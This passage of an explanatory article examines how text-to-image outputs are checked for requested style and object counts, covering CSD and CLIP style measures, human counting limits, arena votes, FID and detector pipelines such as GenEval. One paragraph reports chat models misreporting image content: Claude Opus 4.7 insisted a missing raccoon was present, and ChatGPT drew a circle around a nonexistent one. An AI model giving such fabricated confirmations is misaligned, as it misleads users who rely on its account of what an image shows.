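Real critics don't receive such an instruction, so the 95.4% isn't an estimate of what happens in products. But training can also strengthen a weak tendency. With the usual critic, only 4.5% of the revisions mentioned warm light, yet after one training run at a weight of 2, 25.9% of the pictures had a sunset. The prompts didn't specify the lighting, so the sunsets show that the model's default changed, and the figures don't show whether the trained models would still produce a linocut when asked for one.

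Training on people's preference votes could have a similar effect if voters tend to favour one polished look. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same style prompts and seeds before and after this training, then comparing how well the pictures match the requested styles. Published tests of this kind are hard to find, so preference training is a plausible cause but lacks good direct evidence.

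### Drift across a series or a chain of pictures

A style can also change between pictures in a set. *Why Settle for One?* (2025) presents a benchmark of 596 instructions for sets of pictures, such as one character in several scenes. A language model turns each instruction into questions about what should stay the same, such as the illustration style or the palette. A vision-language model answers the questions for pairs of pictures, and the score depends on the probability it assigns to "yes".

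GPT-4o scored .463 for style, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored .383. When Gemini wrote a separate prompt for each picture and FLUX.1 drew them, the score was only .302. AutoT2IS, which also uses FLUX.1, raised this to .414. It processes the pictures in a set separately for the first two of 20 steps, then lets them influence one another through the attention layers. However, the score for requested objects fell from .791 to .729.

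Each picture also needs a check against the requested style, because four matching photographs would pass a consistency check even if the prompt asked for four linocuts.

The drift can be extreme when each picture depends only on a description of the last one. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau tested this in a study in the journal *Patterns*. They connected SDXL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025). SDXL drew a picture from a starting prompt, LLaVA described it, and SDXL drew the next picture from that description. One starting prompt was about finding an old book with exactly eight pages in a forgotten language.

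They ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each, at seven levels of randomness. According to the paper's abstract, all of them converged on generic pictures with 12 dominant motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) also mentions atmospheric cityscapes and pastoral landscapes. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the same convergence appeared with four other generators and four other describing models. In longer chains of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze attributes much of the convergence to the training data, which reflect what people usually photograph.

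The starting prompt enters such a chain only once, so anything that a description omits is lost. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping the linocut style, and a lost style never came back, only about 35% of chains would still have it after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰). The study therefore provides little evidence about a generator that receives the full request every time. Repeated edits are probably an intermediate case, because an editing model receives the previous picture along with the edit request. Including "linocut print" in every edit request and comparing each result with the original prompt should reduce the risk of losing the style.

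### Texture and general similarity

Early programs compared styles using simple features such as colour and texture. According to *DiffSim*, Gatys and colleagues then described style with Gram matrices. To compute one, a program passes the picture through an image-recognition network. Each channel *i* of a layer responds to some visual pattern, such as a diagonal edge, and *F*ᵢ(*p*) is its response at position *p*. The matrix records which patterns occur together:

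*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) · *F*ⱼ(*p*)

Adding over all positions discards where the patterns are but keeps how strongly they occur, separately and together. The program can then compare two pictures by adding up the squared differences between their matrices.

This should work fairly well for a linocut and a photograph, because flat ink and soft metallic reflections produce different patterns. But the objects have textures too, so a photograph of fur could differ from one of brass as much as two art styles do. The matrix also contains little information about composition or period.

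A simpler method uses CLIP, which turns a picture and a text into vectors. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match. Comparing a picture with the whole prompt is a poor test of style, because a photograph of seven brass keys and a folded map matches most of a prompt that asks for a linocut of them. A better test compares the picture separately with "a linocut print" and "a photograph" and takes the difference between the two scores. CLIP may still associate some objects with one medium more than the other, since landscapes, for instance, are probably more common in linocuts than car parts are.

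### A measure trained on style

Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) aim to keep the style of a picture and ignore its subject. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how researchers trained the network, *f*, which turns a picture into a vector. The training has two parts:

1. A program alters the same picture in two ways that preserve its style, and training brings the two resulting vectors closer together. A change of palette would not be suitable here, because colour is part of style.
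2. For two different pictures *i* and *j*, the program calculates the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ = cos(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)). The target is 1 if the pictures share at least one style label and 0 if they share none. Training raises the similarity of pairs with a shared label relative to the others.

The training set contains about 500,000 pictures from LAION's web images, with labels based on 3,840 style tags in the captions. Captions can be wrong or incomplete, so two linocuts may count as different if only one caption says "linocut". The developers kept only pictures with high automatic aesthetic scores, so rough amateur prints are probably rare in the set.

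Su and colleagues tested CSD and CLIP on pictures that SDXL generated from prompts naming an artist. For each picture, they calculated the similarity to the average of each artist's real works and picked the closest artist. The table gives the percentage of pictures matched to the right artist. CSD's training captions mentioned none of the ten new artists.

| Test | CLIP | CSD | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
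| 100 artists, short prompts | 38.3 | 48.1 | 1 |
| 100 artists, long prompts | 15.1 | 19.7 | 1 |
| 10 new artists, short prompts | 79.0 | 92.0 | 10 |
| 10 new artists, long prompts | 44.9 | 56.8 | 10 |

CSD was better in every test, but it still made many errors among 100 artists. Some of these may be due to pictures whose style was too weak for any measure to recognise. But a version of CLIP that Su and colleagues had trained on generated pictures identified 87% of the 100 artists with short prompts, so the pictures contained clues that CSD missed. With the ten new artists, CSD did slightly better than the specially trained version (92% against 87%), which is an advantage when no measure has been trained for the requested style.

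Recognising an artist is harder in some ways than recognising a linocut, because many artists share a medium. The table therefore doesn't give an error rate for telling prints from photographs.

### The style score in OneIG-Bench

*OneIG-Bench* (2025) uses CSD to compare generators. Each style has several reference pictures, and every generated picture receives its similarity to the closest one. For *n* prompts with *m* pictures each, the score is

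*S* = (1/*n*) Σₖ (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*f*(*G*ₖᵢ), *f*(*R*ₖⱼ))

Here *G*ₖᵢ is the *i*-th picture for prompt *k*, and *R*ₖⱼ is the *j*-th reference for that prompt's style. The benchmark calculates *S* once with CSD and once with a version of CLIP trained on artificially stylised pictures, then averages the two. Using the closest reference makes sense for a varied style, because a bold black-and-white linocut shouldn't score lower for being unlike a delicate one in five colours.

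These are some of the published scores. The ones for Nucleus-Image and Qwen-Image come from *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on an open model of the same name.

| Model | Style score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .462 |
| Nucleus-Image | .430 |
| Qwen-Image | .418 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | .383 |
| FLUX.1-dev | .368 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | .353 |
| SDXL | .332 |
| Janus-Pro | .276 |

The scores are average similarities, not shares of correct pictures, and the benchmark sets no passing score. It also doesn't subtract the similarity a picture would have if the prompt contained no style words. A model whose default look resembles many of the references could therefore score well without responding much to the prompt.

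Stable Diffusion 1.5 does surprisingly well on style for such an old model, even though its score for matching the rest of the prompt (.565) is among the lowest in the benchmark. *OneIG-Bench* suggests that the model's developers may have preserved a wide range of styles when they cleaned its training data. Less preference training could also explain the result, but the models differ in too many ways to tell from the scores.

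FLUX.1-dev scores higher than SDXL, although artists' names often had little effect on its pictures and clearly changed SDXL's. Many artists' names can evidently have little effect on a model that still follows other style words reasonably well, so results with artists' names are a poor guide to how well a model will follow a request for a linocut.

GPT-4o had the best score for following requested styles but the lowest for diversity (.151), which measures how much pictures from the same prompt differ. Similar pictures from one prompt are therefore weak evidence that a model can't move away from its default style.

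### Questions about visible marks

Questions to a vision-language model offer another test of style. "Is this a linocut?" is a poor question, because the model may say yes to anything that looks handmade. It is better to ask about marks that a person could point to:

- Does each colour form flat areas without smooth shading?
- Are the edges of the keys and the map hard?
- Are there short gouge marks in the background or the cleared areas?
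- Is any part out of focus, as in a photograph?

The answers should be yes, yes, yes and no. A cleanly cut linocut may have no visible gouge marks, so unless the user specifically wants them, a "no" to the third question should prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

Vision-language models are imperfect even on simpler questions. In one check by Yin and colleagues, the model agreed with the majority of three people on the main colour in 79% of 300 pictures, counting unclear cases as errors. The figure for the background was 71%. Questions about gouge marks are probably harder, although strong features such as background blur may be easier to recognise.

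### A margin for the linocut

A single similarity score is hard to interpret, because the subject may affect it. Comparing the picture with the model's own output for the same subject, but without the style request, helps to remove that effect. The procedure for the example could be as follows:

1. Collect about 20 real linocuts by different makers, with varied subjects.
2. Generate about ten pictures from "seven brass keys and a folded map on a green table", without "as a linocut print". If the product allows it, use the same seed settings as for the styled pictures.
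3. Use CSD to calculate *a*, the average similarity of the picture under test to the real linocuts.
4. Calculate *b*, the average similarity of the unstyled pictures to the linocuts, and *r*, the average similarity of each linocut to the others.
5. Work out how far the picture has moved from the default look towards a real linocut:

gain = (*a* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

A gain of 0 means the picture is no more like a linocut than the model's usual output. A gain of 1 means it resembles the references as much as they resemble one another. The picture passes if its gain exceeds a fixed threshold. The table uses invented values, with *b* = .20, *r* = .60 and a threshold of 0.7.

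| Picture | *a* | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat inks, hard edges, gouge marks | .55 | 0.88 | pass |
| Smooth digital illustration with a few gouge marks | .38 | 0.45 | fail |
| Glossy photograph | .22 | 0.05 | fail |

The margin has to come from labelled examples. People could sort, say, 50 pictures from the same generator into linocuts and others, and choose the value that best separates the two groups. The procedure combines the reference pictures of *OneIG-Bench* with Su and colleagues' comparison of prompts with and without a name. Its accuracy is unknown until someone tests it on other labelled pictures.

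This test uses an average instead of the closest reference, which *OneIG-Bench* uses, because the closest linocut might happen to show keys. The unstyled pictures also show keys and a map, so subtracting *b* from *a* cancels much of the subject's effect. The test needs extra pictures from the generator, but no access to its internal state.

### Where the margin fails

A woodcut could pass as a linocut because it also has flat ink and hard edges, which place it far from the photograph and close to the references. It would help to add woodcuts and engravings as a comparison group and require the picture to be closer to the linocuts than to that group, provided CSD can distinguish them. If people can't distinguish them either, it makes more sense to accept any convincing relief print.

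The calculation is also unreliable when *r* and *b* are nearly equal, because a small change in *a* then produces a large change in the gain. This happens if the model already draws in a style like linocut by default, or if the references have little in common. In the first case, ordinary photographs of the same objects could replace the unstyled output, which no longer provides a useful contrast.

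With only two or three references, the test may measure one maker's taste. If they all show black birds on white paper, a correct linocut with brass-coloured ink and a green table could fail. Repeating the test with a different reference left out each time shows how much the result depends on each one. If the picture passes with one set and fails with another, the test needs more references.

Mixed styles are even harder to measure. A linocut with watercolour washes should not look like a typical linocut or a typical watercolour, so an average over both sets of references has no clear meaning. In tests by Su and colleagues, pictures prompted with several artists' names were the hardest for every type of method. Separate questions about the cut lines and the washes are probably more useful than one similarity score. Alternatively, the user can supply a few examples of the intended combination.

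The margin may not carry over to another generator. Su and colleagues found that adding labelled pictures from some generators did not help CSD recognise artists in pictures from a generator it had no examples from. Even a faster version of the same model can have a different default look, as the colour shifts show. Anyone who switches generator or version should make new unstyled pictures and check the margin again.

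People may also disagree about the labels. A printmaker might reject a digital imitation that an advertising client would accept, and no threshold can satisfy both. If several people label the examples independently, any they disagree on should go into a separate "unclear" group. The person who requested the linocut should then decide on pictures that score near those examples.

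## Why the failures look correct to a viewer

Anyone who compares the picture with the prompt can see that it is a photograph when the prompt asked for a linocut. It is harder to spot six keys when the prompt asked for seven. At a glance, viewers can recognize the kind of scene and estimate quantities, but they can't count more than about four objects exactly or list what is missing. Careful counting helps, though people often disagree about crowded or badly formed objects. Common ratings don't reliably catch these errors, because viewers' votes mix accuracy with beauty and measures of realism ignore the prompt.

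### What a glance takes in

In *The Discrimination of Visual Number*, Kaufman, Lord and colleagues (1949) flashed random patterns of between one and more than 200 dots on a screen for a fifth of a second and asked people how many they saw. People made almost no errors up to five or six dots, and above that they estimated.

Later work puts the limit nearer four. *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, 2008) compared displays of 1 to 8 dots with displays of 10 to 80. The two sets had the same proportions, so if people estimate both, telling 3 from 4 should be as hard as telling 30 from 40. But people were much more precise with 1 to 4 dots than with 10 to 40, which suggests a separate ability for very small groups.

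Above that, people's estimates roughly follow Weber's law. Suppose a viewer's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15% of the true number. At a glance, the viewer would take six keys for seven or more about 29% of the time, but would take twelve keys for seven or fewer less than 1% of the time.

Viewers recognise the kind of scene almost immediately. In *The Briefest of Glances* (Greene and Oliva, 2009), people needed to see photographs of natural scenes for between 19 and 67 milliseconds to classify 75% of them correctly, depending on the question. They needed less time to judge a property of the whole scene, such as whether it was a large space, than to recognise a mountain or a lake. A viewer of the example would probably grasp "keys on a table" just as fast, and that description fits a picture with six keys.

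These experiments didn't test whether people could tell if generated pictures matched their prompts, so applying them here is an inference. Keys overlap and vary in size, which could make estimates less accurate than with dots, though arranging the keys in a neat row could help. A direct test would show people matched pictures of six and seven keys for a second or two, with and without the prompt, and record how many wrong counts they report.

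### Noticing that something is missing

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a photograph with a changed copy, with a brief blank in between, until the viewer found the difference. An object might vanish, move or change colour. Viewers took about 11 seconds on average to find a change to something of marginal interest, and about 5 seconds for something of central interest. Without the blank, they usually saw the change within about a second.

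Those viewers knew that something was changing, and they saw both versions. Someone looking at a single generated picture can compare it only with the prompt. They can quickly see that the "folded map" in the prompt is missing from the table, but only if they think to look for it.

Expectations can also lead people to remember things that weren't there. Brewer and Treyens (1981), in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*, left people in a graduate student's office for 35 seconds and then asked them what it contained. Nearly a third remembered books, although there were none. A user who has just asked for a map might remember seeing one in an image that lacks it, but this experiment tested memory for a room, so the comparison is loose.

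In a crowded picture, even a deliberate search may not show whether an element is missing, because a hidden element and an absent one look the same until the viewer has searched everywhere. Willison (2026), in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, asked several generators for a picture in the style of *Where's Waldo?*, in which the viewer has to find a raccoon holding a ham radio. He couldn't find one in the picture from OpenAI's gpt-image-1, or in the first one from its successor, gpt-image-2. The gpt-image-2 picture had crowds, a lake and a ham radio booth. At a higher quality setting and a larger size, gpt-image-2 did include a raccoon, at the bottom left.

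Chat systems gave misleading answers when asked about the raccoon. Claude Opus 4.7 maintained that the first picture contained one, which Willison attributes to an instruction card drawn in the corner. Another person asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in a picture where Willison had found none, and it returned a copy with a circle around a raccoon that wasn't in the original. These few trials by individuals show that such errors can happen, but not how often.

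### When people count with care

Agreement between Wadhwa and colleagues' annotators fell from .82 for the smallest requests to .33 for the largest, even though the annotators had rules for difficult cases. They counted merged objects separately if they could tell the bodies apart, counted a cropped object only if clearly distinct, and could mark a picture as ambiguous. Part of the decline may come from the measure, Fleiss' kappa. In its usual form, it treats counts of 87 and 88 as complete disagreement, so the score can fall even if people's errors stay the same percentage of the total.

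In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance had two people count the objects in each picture. They clicked on every object to leave a numbered dot, and they could zoom in. Their counts matched in only 50% to 82% of pictures, depending on the batch. When they differed, a third person counted too, but that count matched one of the first two only about half the time.

The generated crowds are hard to count because objects merge or are only half formed. Poor counting skills can't explain the difficulty, since the same task included clean test pictures with 12 to 30 pasted objects, and 64 of 66 answers on those were exactly right. People sometimes disagreed about whether the generated objects were the requested kind at all, so one person counted none and another counted twenty.

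The final counts were more stable than the individual ones. When new people repeated the whole procedure on 48 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's larger crowds, the two final counts differed by about 13% on average. The final counts can therefore distinguish 12 objects from 20, but they can't confirm that there are exactly 20. Smaller requests were easier to count. In the first three rounds of the study, the first two counts agreed on 74% of pictures for requests of two to eight objects, compared with 52% for requests of 12 to 30.

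People agree much better when they know the target and only have to judge whether the picture meets it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations*, had two researchers judge 216 generated pictures with target quantities of up to 20. The researchers disagreed on two of them. Many of the pictures were probably so far off that a small counting error made no difference. If a picture should have 15 apples, it is wrong whether a person counts nine or ten. Small differences in counting change the verdict only when the count is close to the target.

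### Whether better generators make less visible errors

Wang and colleagues studied pictures for teaching arithmetic in the first three years of school. For 7 + 2 = 9, a picture might show a group of seven objects and a group of two, distinguished by colour, kind of object, position or container. GPT-Image-1, the best of nine image models, got every quantity right in 27.0% of 300 test pictures, and both the quantities and the grouping right in 21.3%.

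The researchers then examined 52 failures from each of four models. Of GPT-Image-1's failures, 57.69% were off by at most three objects. The weaker models made larger errors more often, with 80.77% of Bagel's failures and 71.15% of FLUX.1-dev's off by more than three.

This fits the idea that better generators make smaller errors, but 52 failures from one strong model are weak evidence. Given sampling error alone, the true figure for GPT-Image-1 could be from about 44% to 71%. "At most three" also covers very different cases, because three missing objects are obvious in a group of five but easy to overlook in a group of 18.

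There is a statistical reason to expect the pattern. Suppose a generator's counts for a request of seven keys follow a bell curve around seven. If the standard deviation is 40% of the request, about 31% of the wrong pictures are off by exactly one, with six or eight keys. If it is 15%, fewer pictures are wrong, but 76% of the wrong ones are off by exactly one.

However, newer models can draw objects that are easier to count. Yue and Vance gave several models the same requests for the same sixteen types of object. The first two people agreed on 33% of the pictures from SDXL, a 2023 model, and on 82% of those from the newer Qwen-Image. A near miss from a better generator may therefore be harder to notice at a glance but easier to confirm by counting.

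Reviewers may also become less alert as failures become rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered displays, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The best generators now leave out about one object in a hundred on short prompts, so people who check many pictures for missing objects could have a similar problem. No experiment described here has tested that, and wrong counts are still too common for rarity to be the main difficulty.

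### What a wrong count costs a pupil

Suppose a worksheet for 7 + 2 = 9 shows seven red apples and three green ones. A teacher in a hurry may see two groups of apples and print it. A pupil who counts ten apples may then conclude that seven plus two is ten, or that they miscounted. Here, a small error could do more harm than a large one, because the teacher would be more likely to notice a picture with twenty apples before it reached the pupil.

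The grouping matters as much as the total. If a picture for 12 ÷ 3 = 4 shows groups of four, four and five, it contradicts the equal sharing it should explain. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten primary-school teachers, who all agreed that correct quantities and correct structure together capture how good a picture is for teaching arithmetic.

The study did not measure what pupils learned, so the size of the harm is unknown. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong quantities or structures can mislead learners and advise against using generated pictures in lessons unless a person has checked them. To measure the effect, researchers could give some pupils correct pictures and others pictures with one object too many or too few, then test both groups on the same sums.

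### Votes that mix beauty with accuracy

Public arenas rank image models by showing people two pictures for the same prompt and asking which is better. A rating system such as Elo turns the votes into one number per model, *R*, chosen so that the difference predicts how often A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

With a lead of 100 points, A wins about 64% of the votes. The formula uses only the winner of each vote, so a vote for the prettier picture counts as much as a vote for the more accurate one.

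Winning a side-by-side vote is also weak evidence that a picture is good. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a picture can win because the other one is weak. If both pictures have the wrong number of keys, one of them still wins unless the form lets voters reject both.

The GenOlympiad results show that beauty and accuracy can diverge widely. The table lists the strict score, in per cent, beside an aesthetic score from 0 to 10.

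| Model | Aesthetic score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 5.51 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 5.08 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 4.62 | 15.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.61 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.61 | 37.5 |
| Nano Banana | 2.99 | 5.5 |

GPT-Image-2.5 made the most attractive pictures but met all the hard requirements far less often than GPT-6 Astra. The language model GPT-4.1 gave the aesthetic scores, so people might have ranked the pictures differently. Astra and Sol drew by writing code, which probably explains both their precision and their plainer look. Nano Banana did worst on both attractiveness and accuracy, so the table doesn't show that beauty reduces accuracy.

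However, the models that people vote for generally do follow hard prompts better. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between GenOlympiad's relaxed scores and the ratings in three arenas. Nano Banana Pro was an exception, scoring much higher on GenOlympiad than its middling arena ranks would suggest.

An arena rating is therefore a reasonable first guide to choosing a model. But the correlation is across whole models, so it doesn't show that voters notice a missing key. Better training may make a model's pictures both prettier and more accurate, and the correlation would then appear even if voters judged only beauty. A better test would pair an attractive picture with the wrong count against a plainer correct one and record how often voters choose the correct one.

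### Realism scores that never use the prompt

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common automatic measure of realism. A program passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, which turns each picture into a vector. It then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ, which describe how the values vary together, for the real (*r*) and generated (*g*) sets:

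FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal values of a matrix. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so shuffling them until every picture had the wrong one would leave the FID unchanged. Unsurprisingly, FID did not predict numerical accuracy across the nine systems that Wadhwa and colleagues tested.

FID isn't even a dependable measure of how real a picture looks. In Otani and colleagues' comparison of four models from around 2022, CogView2 had the best FID score, but people ranked it third for realism and preferred Stable Diffusion.

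CLIPScore, which measures the CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt, gave pictures from an older model called LAFITE a score of .82 and real photographs with their own captions only .76. But people rated the photographs higher for matching the text, at 4.78 out of 5 compared with 3.73 for LAFITE's pictures. LAFITE's training used CLIP, which may have raised its score without making its pictures more accurate.

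### Rating forms that separate quality from accuracy

People can judge quality and accuracy separately if the form has a question for each. Otani and colleagues had people rate, on five-point scales, whether a picture looks real or AI-generated and how well it matches the text. The model LAFITE scored 1.77 for realism and 3.73 for matching the text, while the model GLIDE scored 2.56 and 2.96. A single vote between them would have hidden that GLIDE's pictures looked more real and LAFITE's matched the text better.

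The wording of rating labels strongly affects how much raters agree. In a trial with 200 pictures, Otani and colleagues compared general labels with more specific ones, such as labels for how much of the text the picture matches. The specific labels raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from .07 to .26 for matching the text and from .18 to .39 for realism. Hiring only workers with Amazon's "Masters" status raised it further, to .44 and .53.

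Small studies can still give the wrong ranking. The order of the four models in this comparison became consistent only after people had rated pictures for more than 100 prompts. With few ratings per picture, Stable Diffusion sometimes appeared to match the text better than real photographs did. Published studies often leave out the details needed to judge this. Of 37 papers that Otani and colleagues surveyed, 20 included human ratings, only four stated how many ratings each picture received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

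This form needs changes for the keys. The question about realism would give a perfect linocut a low score because it doesn't look like a real photograph. The question about the text could also give too high a score, because a picture with six keys but everything else correct might get four points out of five.

A checklist avoids both problems by asking about each atom. The one below combines the click-and-count task from Yue and Vance with questions about the rest of the prompt:

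1. Click on every key in the picture. If there are none, say so.
2. Do the objects you clicked on look like keys: clearly, partly or not at all?
3. What colour and material do they appear to be?
4. Click on the map, if there is one. Can you see folds?
5. What are the keys and the map resting on, and what colour is it?
6. Does the picture have flat areas of ink and hard edges?
7. How attractive is the picture?

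The first question leaves out the number seven because someone who knows the request may see about the right number of keys and write "seven" without counting. The organiser compares the answer with the prompt afterwards. The second question comes from a pilot in which people counted shapes that didn't really look like the named object. Viewers have to find the map to click on it, so they can't just assume it is there. The question about beauty comes last so it is less likely to influence the other answers.

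Counting takes longer than voting but is still practical. In Yue and Vance's study, one count took less than a minute and cost $0.10. Two people should count independently, and a third should count if they disagree. Every question needs an "unsure" option. If several people are unsure whether two shafts belong to one key or two, the picture doesn't clearly show seven keys, whatever number they choose.

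## Checking counts and objects with detectors

A detector can count objects faster than a person and without fatigue, but its count depends on settings that someone has to choose, so the same picture can pass with one setting and fail with another. Detectors do fairly well with a few separate objects in ordinary photographs. They make far more errors with crowds and with pictures that look different from their training data, including those in unfamiliar styles.

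### Seven keys, step by step

A detector check of the keys has six steps:

1. Name the category. "Key" can also mean a piano key or the legend of a map, so "metal key" is a safer search term. With "brass key", a missing box could mean either a missing key or a key of the wrong metal.
2. Collect the boxes. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Remove duplicates. Detectors often draw two boxes around one object. The program keeps the most confident box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next most confident box that remains.
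4. Delete every box whose confidence is below a threshold.
5. Count the remaining boxes.
6. Compare the count with seven.

The usual measure of overlap between two boxes *A* and *B* is

overlap = area shared by *A* and *B* / total area covered by *A* and *B*

Suppose a picture really does contain seven keys, two of which cross, and the detector returns nine boxes. The values are invented.

| Box | What it surrounds | Confidence | Overlap |
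|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | five separate keys | .91 to .96 | none |
| F | a key that crosses another | .86 | .55 with G |
| G | the key underneath it | .62 | .55 with F |
| A2 | the same key as A | .74 | .78 with A |
| H | a mark on the map | .38 | none |

The count then depends on the two settings:

| Overlap limit | Threshold .3 | Threshold .5 | Threshold .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
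| .7 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| .9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The picture is correct, but only two of the nine combinations give seven, and one of those does so by accident. With an overlap limit of .5 and a threshold of .3, the program deletes the key underneath and counts the mark on the map instead. The same mark could also cause a false accept, because a limit of .7 and a threshold of .3 would still give seven if the key underneath were missing from the picture.

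The picture is therefore worth saving with its boxes drawn on it. A person who sees a box around a mark on the map can correct the count immediately, which they couldn't do from the "7" alone.

### GenEval's pipeline

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark that uses steps like these. Its 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of" followed by a number and an object. They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counts from two to four, the colour of one object, the relative position of two objects, and two objects in different colours. The detector, Mask2Former, was trained on COCO, a set of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

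For most tasks, the pipeline keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting, Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, because the detector produced too many low-confidence boxes for pictures with several objects of one kind. Removing more duplicate boxes did not help. To check a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose among the possible colours. To check a position, it compares the centres of the boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

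At release, the pipeline matched human annotators' judgments of correctness in 83% of cases, almost as often as pairs of annotators matched each other (88%). Ghosh and colleagues had collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images, of which two thirds were generated and the rest were retrieved from the web. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the pipeline matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore matched annotators in 80% of cases overall, even with a passing score chosen separately for each task, and was 22 points behind the pipeline on counting.

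That result doesn't extend to the keys. COCO's list of objects includes a dining table but no key or map, so this detector can't look for two of the three objects. Its known errors could also affect this example. It can put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box, and clip art is harder for it than photographs, so a linocut might be too. The colour check can go wrong when an object has holes, because the cut-out may include what lies behind them. Many keys have a hole in the handle, and here a green table would show through it.

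### The audit of December 2025

Two years later, Kamath and colleagues tested whether the pipeline's judgments still matched people's. They generated a picture for each of the 553 prompts with eight models, and a second set from rewritten prompts with the six models whose training had included prompt rewriting. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 annotations (553 × 14 × 3). Kamath and colleagues used the majority judgment for each picture, and all three people agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

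The table gives the scores without rewriting, in per cent. The last column comes from a simple calculation explained below.

| Generator | People | Pipeline | Pipeline with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| SDXL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
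| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

People ranked Gemini first, but the pipeline ranked it third and scored it 17.7 points lower than people did. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, so errors of this size can easily reverse a comparison. The pipeline failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures and people failed 6.9%, so at least 72% of the pipeline's rejections were wrong.

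Rewriting the prompts raised Gemini's score to 96.7% when people judged the images and 82.1% when the pipeline did. With rewritten prompts, all four of the newest models scored at least 94.8% with human judges, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in what generators draw. A detector learns an object's shape along with the views and surroundings that usually come with it. In COCO, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a confidence of .91, but labelled one from Bagel as a bench, and the pipeline reported no dining table. The newer picture lacked the cues the detector relied on. The fixed position rules can cause similar errors. The bounding box of a suitcase under a table overlaps the table's, so a correct picture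 will probably fail.

However, the gap would have grown even if the detector's error rates had stayed the same. Suppose the pipeline always rejects 15% of correct pictures and always accepts 15% of wrong ones. If people accept a share *h* of the pictures, then

pipeline score = 0.85 × *h* + 0.15 × (1 − *h*)

False accepts and false rejects largely cancel out when the generator is weak, but a strong generator makes hardly any wrong pictures, so nearly all the errors are false rejects. The last column of the table uses this formula, with 15% chosen to roughly fit the scores. It comes within about five points of every observed score and reproduces most of the growth in the gap.

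The totals alone are therefore weak evidence that the detector has become worse at recognising correct pictures. Comparing Gemini with Qwen-Image gives better evidence, because people scored them nearly the same but the pipeline scored Gemini six points lower. Something about the look of Gemini's pictures probably lowers its score. A direct test would compare how often the pipeline rejects each generator's pictures when people had accepted them. Whatever the cause, this check would reject about one in five or more of Gemini's correct pictures.

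The original GenEval benchmark is still in use. *RAISE* (2026), published three months after the audit, describes a method for checking and revising pictures and reports an overall GenEval score of 0.94. Gemini scored only 0.82 on the pipeline with rewritten prompts, although people accepted nearly all of its pictures. A score of 0.94 therefore probably requires pictures that are easy for the detector to recognise as well as correct. *RAISE* uses automatic tools to decide what to revise, which may favour such pictures, and human labels would be needed to show how much of the gain is real. GenEval 2, the replacement by Kamath and colleagues, instead uses a vision-language model to answer a question about each atom.

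### A score weighted by confidence

Wadhwa and colleagues tried to rely less on a single detector and a single threshold. NumBench combines OW-DETR, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, three detectors that can detect categories beyond COCO's 80. It removes duplicate detections separately for each category, then computes the score in four stages.

It starts by adjusting the confidences, because a value of .9 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector:

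ρ = σ(logit(raw confidence) / τ)

Here logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and σ is its inverse. τ, fitted on 5,000 separate images, is 1.15 for OW-DETR, 1.42 for Grounding DINO and 0.93 for OWL-ViT. A raw confidence of .9 becomes .87, .82 and .91 respectively.

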